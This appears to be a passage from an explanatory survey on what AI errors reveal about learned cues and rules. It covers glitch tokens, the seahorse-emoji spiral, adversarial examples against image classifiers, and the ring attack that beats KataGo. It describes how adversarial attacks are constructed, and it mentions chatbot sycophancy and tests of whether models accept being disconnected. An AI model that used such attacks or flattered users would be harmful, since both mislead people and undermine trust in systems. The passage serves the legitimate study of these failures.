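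The model's inability to print the token, by contrast, was learned. The training text hardly ever continued with that token, so many small updates taught the model to give it a very low probability. This is an accurate prediction about the training text, and it becomes a fault only when somebody asks for the word. The rest of the network was also well trained, which is why GPT-3 could respond to a nearly meaningless vector with a fluent insult.

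An engineer with the weights could test how much of the misreading is chance by replacing the token's input vector with a random one of the same length. If the model then reads " Nameeee" as something else entirely, the original reading was an accident of the starting values. If several random vectors all make the model read the token as an emoji or a mathematical expression, the misreading would be closer to a learned default for unfamiliar input.

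### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, users discovered that asking a chatbot about a seahorse emoji could make it correct itself repeatedly. The chatbot said that the emoji existed, printed a fish or a horse, retracted the answer and tried again, sometimes for many lines. Heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* sums up ChatGPT's response as "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all."

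The best-known analysis is *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), a blog post by the AI researcher Theia Vogel. Vogel found the same false claim in models from several companies. These included GPT-5 and Claude, according to duncan.dev, a blog that quotes the post, and Google's Gemini, according to a summary by nyxt on the site Feedbagel.

Vogel suggests two reasons for the false claim. Many people misremember a seahorse emoji, so the training text may repeat their mistake. Or the models may have generalised from the many other sea creatures that have an emoji. A formal proposal to add a seahorse failed in 2018. Training a model on text that never mentions a seahorse emoji would help to distinguish these explanations, because only under the second would we expect the model to still claim that the emoji exists. Under either explanation, the models learned the false claim.

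A false claim alone would give a wrong answer and no spiral. To explain the rest, Vogel used the logit lens, a method for examining a network's intermediate steps. A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to a running vector for the current position in the text. Normally the software multiplies this vector by the output matrix only after the last layer. The logit lens does so earlier. In the notation of *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), which uses the method to study how models represent meaning across languages, the result at layer $\ell$ is

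$$p^{\text{logitlens}} = \mathrm{softmax}(O\,h^{\ell}),$$

where $O$ is the output matrix and $h^{\ell}$ is the running vector after that layer. The lens therefore gives the probabilities that the model would produce if it stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and found that the intermediate predictions made intuitive sense. In GPT-2, they approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer.

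When a model is about to output the seahorse emoji, the lens shows pieces of the idea in the middle layers, such as "horse" and the beginning of an emoji. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes Brian Huang's explanation of what happens next. To output any token, the network has to build a vector similar to that token's output vector. An emoji's vector could be arbitrary, but in practice it is roughly the sum of a vector for the object and a vector for "emoji". So the network can build "fish" plus "emoji" to get the fish emoji, and it builds "seahorse" plus "emoji" in the same way.

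Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but three are enough to show the problem. Suppose they stand for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and the network has built the vector (3, 2, 4). Suppose also that only four vocabulary entries are relevant:

| Entry | Output vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 7 | 64% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 6 | 24% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 9% |
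| Car emoji | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 3% |

A seahorse emoji with the vector (1, 1, 1) would have a logit of 9 and a probability of about 83%. Without it, the fish is the most probable entry by a comfortable margin. Softmax calculates each entry's probability only relative to the other entries, so the final probabilities don't show that the best match is missing. A larger vocabulary would not help, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, has no code for a seahorse.

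The decoding rule then selects the fish, which is added to the context. The fish's input vector is well trained, so the network now processes a text in which a fish appears where a seahorse should be, and a correction is likely to follow. But the context still contains the claim that the emoji exists, which makes another attempt likely, and the network builds much the same vector as before. It may output the fish again or, with random sampling, the horse. Each wrong symbol makes another correction likely, until the model happens to stop making attempts or to output a statement that there is no such emoji.

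Futurism attributed the spirals to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to give users the answer they seem to want. Sycophancy could contribute to the first "yes", but it does not explain why the substitutes are fish and horses. If it were the cause, a chatbot would also affirm almost any emoji a user hoped for. Asking about dozens of nonexistent emoji, some that people often misremember as real and some that nobody does, would show how much sycophancy matters.

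Spicker (2026) describes the problem as a gap between a model's knowledge of the world and its knowledge of its own output vocabulary. This fits the step where the model outputs a fish emoji, but the models are also wrong about an ordinary fact, whether Unicode includes the emoji they were asked for. Heise found that Gemini and Meta AI correctly said the emoji does not exist and mentioned a blog post about the phenomenon, which they may have found through a web search or in newer training data. In either case, the correct fact was enough to prevent the spiral, without any change to how the models build emoji.

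### What the logit lens cannot prove

The lens shows what an intermediate vector resembles, but not whether the later layers use that resemblance. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which applies the lens to models that reason in Japanese, says its results should count as "suggestive rather than causal evidence". To get causal evidence for the seahorse, researchers could subtract the "emoji" part of the vector in a middle layer and check whether the model prints the word "seahorse" instead of a fish. If it still prints a fish, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

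The lens is also limited to describing vectors in terms of existing tokens, so it cannot display a seahorse emoji, just as the model cannot print one. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* notes that the method is suited to ideas that a single token can express. When the lens shows "horse" and part of an emoji, the network may have built one combined idea, as Huang's account assumes, or it may hold several separate candidates, such as a horse emoji and a fish emoji, that compete until the last layer. These two cases could look very similar through the lens.

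The lens also works better on some models than on others, because it assumes that the middle layers represent tokens in the same way as the last layer, and this is only approximately true. nostalgebraist later reported that a modified version helped dramatically with some models, and other researchers have since developed a "tuned lens" that learns a separate correction for each layer. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three methods for changing models' behaviour, one of them based on the logit lens, on 36 models from 14 families, and found that their performance varied widely. The lens requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can apply it to open models but not to GPT-5 or Claude. The claim that those models fail in the same way internally is based on the similarity of their answers.

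### Accidents of one vocabulary and errors that many models share

The spread of the two failures across models is better evidence about learning than any single strange answer. Glitch tokens depend on a particular vocabulary: " SolidGoldMagikarp" disrupted models that shared GPT-2's tokenizer, and " Nameeee" disrupted DeepSeek's. The seahorse spiral appeared in models from different companies, which have different weights and different vocabularies. An accident of random starting values would be unlikely to recur like that, whereas a shared error is what one would expect from models that learned from similar text. (Some may also have trained on one another's output, which would make the agreement less impressive.)

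The seahorse case also fits a short rule, "combine the object with 'emoji' and print the closest symbol". The rule predicts that a request for a fish emoji will succeed and that a request for a seahorse emoji will produce a fish or a horse. A further testable prediction is that other missing emoji will come out as their nearest neighbours whenever the model accepts that they exist. No comparable rule predicts how a model will respond to " Nameeee".

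The two problems also need different repairs. Developers can delete an undertrained token from the vocabulary, so that the tokenizer splits the string into smaller, well-trained pieces. Deleting tokens would not fix the seahorse error, so developers have to change what the model writes about the emoji or how it responds to its first wrong symbol. Pre-training helps little with the wrong symbol, because the model predicts text that people wrote and never has to continue after its own mistake, such as producing a fish instead of a seahorse. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own output, so a reward for stopping after the first fish could teach it to stop.

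## Errors that show which cues and rules a model uses

An attacker can make an image classifier confidently label a photograph of a dog as an aeroplane by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. Other classifiers often mislabel the altered photograph too, including ones trained from different random starting weights. As with the seahorse emoji, an error that recurs across separately trained models probably comes from something they all learned. Such errors can therefore reveal which cues a classifier uses, although researchers have argued since 2019 about how much.

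An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a small limit, so that a model misclassifies it while a person would still get it right. If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the original image and $\delta$ the alteration, the attacker looks for a $\delta$ with

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

Attackers usually find $\delta$ with a procedure similar to training, except that it adjusts the image instead of the weights. They compute how each pixel affects the probability of the wrong class, change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that probability, trim any change that exceeds the limit $\epsilon$, and repeat. A common limit is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

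### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that classifiers fail on adversarial examples because they are sensitive to patterns that do predict the right class. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns to use a faint texture that predicts cats as readily as it learns to use a pair of ears. Many researchers had previously regarded adversarial examples as flukes caused by too little training data or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

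They call such a pattern a useful but non-robust feature. For a task with two classes, written $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $\phi$ is a number computed from the image, and it is useful but non-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\phi(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] < 0.$$

A feature can agree with the class on average even though an attacker can make it disagree with a small change. Suppose each of a thousand pixels is on average 0.1 brighter than normal in photographs of cats and 0.1 darker in photographs of dogs, and each varies independently of the others with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. But the sum of all thousand differences from normal brightness averages 100 for cats and −100 for dogs, with a standard deviation of about 32, so its sign gives the right answer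 99.9% of the time. Darkening every pixel by 0.2, a fifth of its standard deviation, turns a typical cat's sum into a typical dog's.

To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the next class on the list, then labelled it with that class. For example, a photograph that still looked like a cat to a person was labelled "deer". They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In a second version they picked each new label at random, and they repeated both versions on a reduced form of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

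| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels moved to the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The lowest accuracy in that column, 43.7%, is the most impressive, because a network that had learned what people see in those training images would call every unaltered cat a deer and get almost everything wrong. The network must have learned from the imperceptible alterations, and the patterns in those alterations must also occur in unaltered photographs of deer.

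The version with random labels is weaker evidence. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the attack may also slightly strengthen cues that people can see, and attributed at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy to this leakage. Leakage cannot explain the result with shifted labels, where visible cues point to the wrong class. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and replicated the effect, with 62.0% accuracy for random labels and 33.4% for shifted labels, though the second figure is rather lower than the original.

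Adversarial training provides some further support. In this method, developers attack the training images and teach the network to classify them correctly. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy under an attack of strength 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 94.1% to 87.8%. We would expect this loss if the network had to give up fragile but useful cues.

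### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed them by changing the attacker's objective. His attack tries to make one network $f$ choose the wrong class while ten other networks $f_i$, trained on the same photographs from different random weights, keep choosing the right one. It minimises

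$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $y$ the true class and $y_{\text{target}}$ the class the attacker wants.

Nakkiran's attack fooled the network it targeted 98.6% of the time, but the altered photographs fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on his examples classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on examples from the ordinary attack at the same strength. The network trained on his examples gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned to call cats deer, as a person would have from the same training set.

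He also showed how training can create a weakness that doesn't correspond to anything in the data. He generated 10,000 images that were either all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and gave one in ten the wrong label. If black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A large network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image when the pixel values changed by 0.01. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data, before it memorised the wrong labels.

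In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted these results. They said they had meant only that fixing bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They also welcomed the finding that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks and that networks learn nothing from them, because their theory links these two properties. In that theory, an alteration fools a second network if both networks learned the same fragile pattern.

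Crawford and colleagues estimated how often each kind occurs by comparing each attacked network with four others trained from different random weights. If the alteration hardly changed the other networks' outputs, they counted it as a bug. By their most generous threshold, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network were bugs at a strength of 3/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Very small alterations therefore often exploit accidents of one set of weights, while larger ones mostly exploit patterns that the networks share.

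The bugs also usually stop working when the image changes slightly. When Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured images that they had built to fool only one network, about 86% went back to their correct class. Images from ordinary attacks kept the wrong class about 95% of the time.

Training can produce a bug that recurs on every correct run of the same weights but doesn't appear in a second network trained on the same photographs. The second network doesn't share the bug, so it reveals very little about the cues a network uses on ordinary photographs. An attack that also works on other networks is better evidence about learned cues.

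### Patterns that come from the network as well as the data

A pattern can be useful for prediction without being a property of cats or deer. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) compares some of these features to a lens flare, the streak of light that a camera adds when it points towards the sun. A lens flare is regular enough to show where the sun was, but it comes from light passing through the lens, so nobody looking at the scene would find it. Buckner thinks some non-robust features may be real patterns that only an alien kind of perception can pick up, and others may be artefacts of deep learning. He calls for a theory to tell them apart.

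He connects the problem to a riddle of the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Each has also been "grue", an invented term that applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. As with Kripke's quus, past observations fit both descriptions equally well. People expect the next emeralds to be green and find "grue" absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to justify that preference. The question becomes more practical when a classifier relies on a texture people cannot see to label new photographs, and is usually right.

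The high accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues reported don't show whether a feature is an artefact, since artefacts can be predictive too. In a more informative experiment, they built a training set meant to contain only the cues that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way became somewhat robust. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network classified 42.2% of photographs correctly under an attack of strength 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for the adversarially trained one. At strength 8/255, the new network classified only 2.0% correctly.

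*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful at all. According to Crawford and colleagues, it took the gap in robustness as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. They explain the gap differently. Most of the successful attacks on the new network at 8/255 also affected its sister networks, so fragile features had apparently come back, even though the training images were supposed to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on both the dataset and how a network processes the images. This is close to Buckner's idea of an artefact, although it doesn't show that any particular feature is one.

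### Interference between overlapping directions

More recent work asks what inside a network makes it so sensitive. A network represents a feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. It can represent far more features than it has dimensions if it lets the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The cost is interference. If $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly the feature is present, then the network's reading of feature $j$ is

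$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

If all feature directions are at right angles, unrelated features add nothing to the model's reading for "car". Suppose instead that fifty unrelated features each overlap with "car" by 0.1. An ordinary photograph might contain three of them at full strength, which adds 0.3 to the reading. An attacker can raise all fifty by 0.2 each, which adds $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1$, as much as a real car would. Each change is small, and together they look like noise to a person.

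Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks that had to fit many classes into few dimensions. They calculated what the best attack should be from the angles between the directions, and the attacks that standard software found matched it closely (a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match). When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

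The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When features often occur together, a network has fewer ways to arrange their directions. Networks trained on strongly correlated data from different random starting weights arranged them almost identically, and 98% of attacks on one also worked on another. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements varied and only 5% of attacks transferred.

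The evidence from realistic classifiers is more mixed. For CIFAR-10 networks with a two-dimensional layer before the output, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. When the layer had ten dimensions, one per class, the correlation was 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that interference is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but do not claim that it is necessary.

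Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition made a network easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could show only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in a real network. They also reinterpret the experiment with wrong labels, suggesting that the alterations contain jumbled traces of circuits that are useful on ordinary photographs, and that a new network can learn from those traces.

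Researchers now broadly accept that standard attacks mostly change patterns that a classifier also uses on ordinary photographs, and that other attacks exploit accidents of one set of weights. Crawford and colleagues describe the theory of non-robust features as widely accepted, except that it does not explain the second kind of attack. Researchers do not agree on the underlying mechanism, as Gorton and Lewis say directly, and Stevinson and colleagues think several causes contribute.

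### Right answers from snow and image borders

A classifier can also rely on a cue that people can easily see but did not intend it to use. The standard example is a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, described in "*Why Should I Trust You?*", a 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. They deliberately created the fault by training the classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then mistook a husky in snow for a wolf, and a program that estimated which parts of the photograph had influenced the answer highlighted the snow.

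The paper tested whether explanations help people judge a model. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 10 said they trusted the classifier before seeing any explanations, and only 3 did afterwards. The case shows that a classifier can learn such a cue when the data favour it. It is not evidence of how often this happens in practice, although it is sometimes retold as an accidental discovery.

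In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested image classifiers on ordinary benchmarks. Their software covered up more and more of a photograph for as long as the classifier remained confident. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 still gave confident answers when 95% of the image was hidden and people could make nothing of the rest. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, the university's own account of the study, reports that a classifier could reach more than 90% confidence from little more than an image's borders, and that a network classified traffic lights and street signs from backgrounds, edges or patterns in the sky.

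Unlike an adversarial attack, this method leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. A mostly blank image is still a strange input, so a confident answer to it might reveal only how a network treats blank images. Carter and colleagues reasonably reply that the leftover patterns are valid statistical regularities of the benchmark and are enough on their own for high accuracy on its test photographs. This means that something in the borders predicts the class in new photographs from the same source.

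The test photographs share the regularity, so the classifier labels them correctly and the usual accuracy score cannot expose the problem. Buda and colleagues call these correct answers errors of justification. The classifier starts to give wrong answers on photographs from elsewhere, such as one of a traffic light against an unfamiliar sky. Carter and colleagues found that averaging several networks, or randomly hiding parts of the input during training, reduced the problem somewhat. The MIT article suggests that the better remedy may be to change the data, for instance by photographing objects against uninformative backgrounds.

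### A street map inside a network

Other failures seem to reveal a faulty rule instead of a faulty cue. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west", and the models learned to predict the next turn. They never saw a map of the street network, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Their turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route.

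Vafa and colleagues explain why a score like that can mislead. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, any column that is not full is a legal choice, so a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board. A better test is whether a model allows exactly the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The taxi models often treated such routes differently. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. The models also performed badly when they had to take detours, which Vafa and colleagues attributed to the incoherent maps.

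In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of one of these models, which had learned from random walks through the city. They confirmed that it fails. In their version of the detour test, a program overrides the model three times out of four and forces the legal turn that the model rated least likely. All streets stay open, but the model has to continue from wherever the forced turns lead. It made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides. Without forced turns, it did so on 8.5% of rides between distant points.

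Yet they found a rather good map inside the model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the model's internal numbers whether the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. The model also uses this information. When they changed its internal position to an intersection next to the destination, it made the turn that would complete the ride from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The evidence for streets is a little weaker. When they set the model's internal position to an intersection and gave it a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets, and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

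The model fails because it loses track of where it is on the map, and the cause is again interference. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its internal space. When a ride has gone on for at least 60 turns and the destination is still at least 20 turns away, the signal for the current position becomes much weaker. This situation makes up 0.1% of positions on rides like those in training and 5.4% in the test between distant points. A wrong intersection can then give the strongest signal, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. Beckmann and colleagues removed the noise from the position signal, and the probability of an illegal turn fell by between 63% and 90%, depending on the type of failure. (About 6% of the illegal turns were just unlucky draws at temperature 1.)

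They also checked the test that compares routes ending at the same place, by keeping the pairs of routes the same and moving the shared destination further away. The score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the model still placed both routes at the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases. So the test had partly measured how hard the rest of the ride was. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already tried to avoid this problem by choosing test rides that needed no more planning than the training rides, so that errors would be more likely to reflect the map.

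Vafa and colleagues count a model as having recovered a map only if it can output all the legal routes and no others. The taxi model still fails that test, regardless of what it represents internally. But the explanation that its failures come from an incoherent internal map no longer holds, at least for this model. Vafa and colleagues also trained models on shortest routes, and the detailed findings about the random-walk model may not apply to those.

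### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was searching deeply enough to play at a superhuman level, yet human amateurs can beat the attacking program. It wins by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

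The attack also worked against other leading Go programs without further training. It is simple enough that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned it and beat KataGo without a computer's help. These results make it unlikely that the weakness is an accident of one set of weights.

Go programs' weakness against ring-shaped groups of stones has proved hard to fix. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues, tested three defences: training on hand-made positions that contain the ring, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against them. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the ring. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular rings but not a general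 rule that covers all of them.

### Ruling out a rule without finding the right one

KataGo's losses show that it misjudges whether some groups of stones are safe, but not which rule it uses to judge them. One possibility is that it counts the same stones twice when they form a ring. Its network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board, and a signal that travels around a ring might return to its start. The third defence partly tested this idea by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The ring still worked, so an explanation that applies only to convolutional networks is incomplete, though double counting could still occur in some other form.

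Labeling the husky in the snow as a wolf shows that the classifier does not go by the animal alone, but this error, too, fits several rules equally well: "snow means wolf", "a white background means wolf" and "a bright picture means wolf". Counterfactual tests can separate them. A husky in front of a white wall should be labeled a wolf under the second rule but not the first, and a dim photograph of a husky in snow should be labeled a wolf under the first but not the third. The highlighted snow in the 2016 study narrows the options less than it seems to, because those pixels are also white and bright.

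## Errors that differ from one run to the next

An image classifier that mistakes a husky in snow for a wolf makes the same mistake every time it processes the photograph. Chatbots and agents usually choose their words by random sampling, so they can fail a task in one run and succeed in the next, and two failures may have little in common. This variation does not by itself show that their errors follow no rule.

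Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error varies from one run to the next. They asked whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The "hot mess" idea comes from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of the paper, who questioned the assumption that a superintelligent system would also be "supercoherent" and pointed out that humans are very intelligent and often incoherent.

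### Bias, variance and guessing

Suppose a researcher runs one model many times on the same question. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues use the standard decomposition

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

and define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. A score of 0 means that the model always makes the same errors, and a score of 1 means that all its error comes from scatter.

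The version based on squared error, called the Brier score, is the easiest to work through. On a question with four options, each answer becomes a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If $y$ is the right answer, $f$ the answer in one run and $\bar f$ the average over all runs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2 = \|y-\bar f\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f-f\|^2 .$$

A wrong answer differs from the right one in two places, so its squared error is 2, and a right answer has an error of 0.

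| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks an option at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 60% of the time, errors spread evenly | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The guessing model's average answer is 0.25 for every option, so its bias² is $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. The remaining 0.75 of its total error of 1.5 is variance.

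Pure guessing does not get the highest score on this version. If a model is wrong with probability $e$ and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, its total error is $2e$, its bias² is $4e^2/3$, and its error-incoherence is

$$1 - \tfrac{2}{3}e .$$

A model that is wrong 5% of the time scores 0.97. A model that is rarely wrong can therefore score near 1 if its errors are scattered.

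### What Hägele and colleagues found

The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Every question had at least 30 samples. On GPQA and MMLU, these came from three runs with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so part of the measured variance comes from differences in the prompts.

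For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main results use another version of the decomposition, based on logarithms of probabilities, and the Claude and OpenAI models gave a probability for each option instead of a single letter. The Brier version showed the same trends. For SWE-bench, the researchers compared which unit tests (automatic checks of the code) each repair passed.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on all these tasks. Difficulty could explain this, since models reason for longer on questions they often get wrong. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was much more incoherent than the shorter half, although about as accurate.

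The extra scatter in that comparison could also come from the questions, because a short plausible argument may exist for only one or two of the options, while longer arguments can support any of them. Length itself also seems unlikely to be the cause, since a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of thought may simply be a sign that the model is unsure.

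The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 32 billion weights, reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on the easiest questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

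In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million weights) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right target before they learned to follow a long path to it reliably. But these networks always chose the most likely token, so each starting point led to the same end point every time. The variance came from using 4,096 different starting points, which means that a completely deterministic procedure can score as highly incoherent.

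Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, reduced variance but left bias unchanged. With 320 samples per question from o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. For the model in the table that is right 60% of the time, averaging four answers would cut variance from 0.59 to 0.15 and error-incoherence from 0.73 to 0.41. An agent can rarely use this method, because it can't undo a deleted file or a sent email and try again.

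The paper also reports the survey from Sohl-Dickstein's original post. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. Eleven people's impressions are weak evidence about machines, particularly because the coherence question combined several ideas, such as having a single goal and not undermining oneself.

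### A score that rises with accuracy

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object to the measure itself. They show that when each sample is a single letter, the logarithmic version comes down to a simple ratio:

$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{\sum_i (1-\hat p_{m,i})}{\sum_i (1-\hat p_{g,i})}$$

For question $i$, $\hat p_{m,i}$ is the share of samples that give the model's most common answer, and $\hat p_{g,i}$ is the share that give the right answer. If the most common answer is right, the two shares are equal and the question's score is about 1, even if the model rarely errs.

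Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options. A set with eight right answers and one wrong one scored 1.000. A set with the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scored 0.125, and an even three-way split scored 0.940.

The share of a model's error that varies between runs can rise with model size even if larger models aren't more erratic. Suppose a small model always gets certain questions wrong and a larger one always gets them right. Those questions add to the small model's total error but not to the large model's, so the share is higher for the large model even if it changes its answers just as often on all other questions.

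Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to Hägele and colleagues' data, including how often two samples disagree and how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same happened on GPQA.

Both results can be true. Larger models varied less, but their consistent errors fell even faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error in some model families. Hägele and colleagues claimed only that this share grew, and they said clearly that total error falls with size. Still, "hot mess" suggests that behaviour becomes more erratic as models grow, when it became less erratic on these tests.

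This objection is weaker against the finding about reasoning length. Accuracy falls as questions require more reasoning, and lower accuracy by itself should usually reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. Errors in the answer keys might account for some of the rise, since the decomposition assumes there are none. If the key has the wrong answer to an easy question, a model that gives the true answer 30 times out of 30 counts as consistently wrong, which would lower error-incoherence on easy questions in particular.

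### Stable rules with varying answers

Bias is measured against a chosen target, so the same outputs can count as perfect or as full of error depending on the target, as when an answer key is wrong. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter gave the example of games in which the best strategy is random. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect player picks each move a third of the time. If someone sets "rock" as the right answer, the Brier version gives this player a bias² of 0.67, a variance of 0.67 and an error-incoherence of 0.5. If the target is the best possible mix of moves, the player makes no error.

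This does not undermine the results on GPQA, because a system gains nothing by varying its answers to a chemistry question with one right answer. But it limits what those results imply about negotiation, games or creative writing, where variation can be part of doing the task well.

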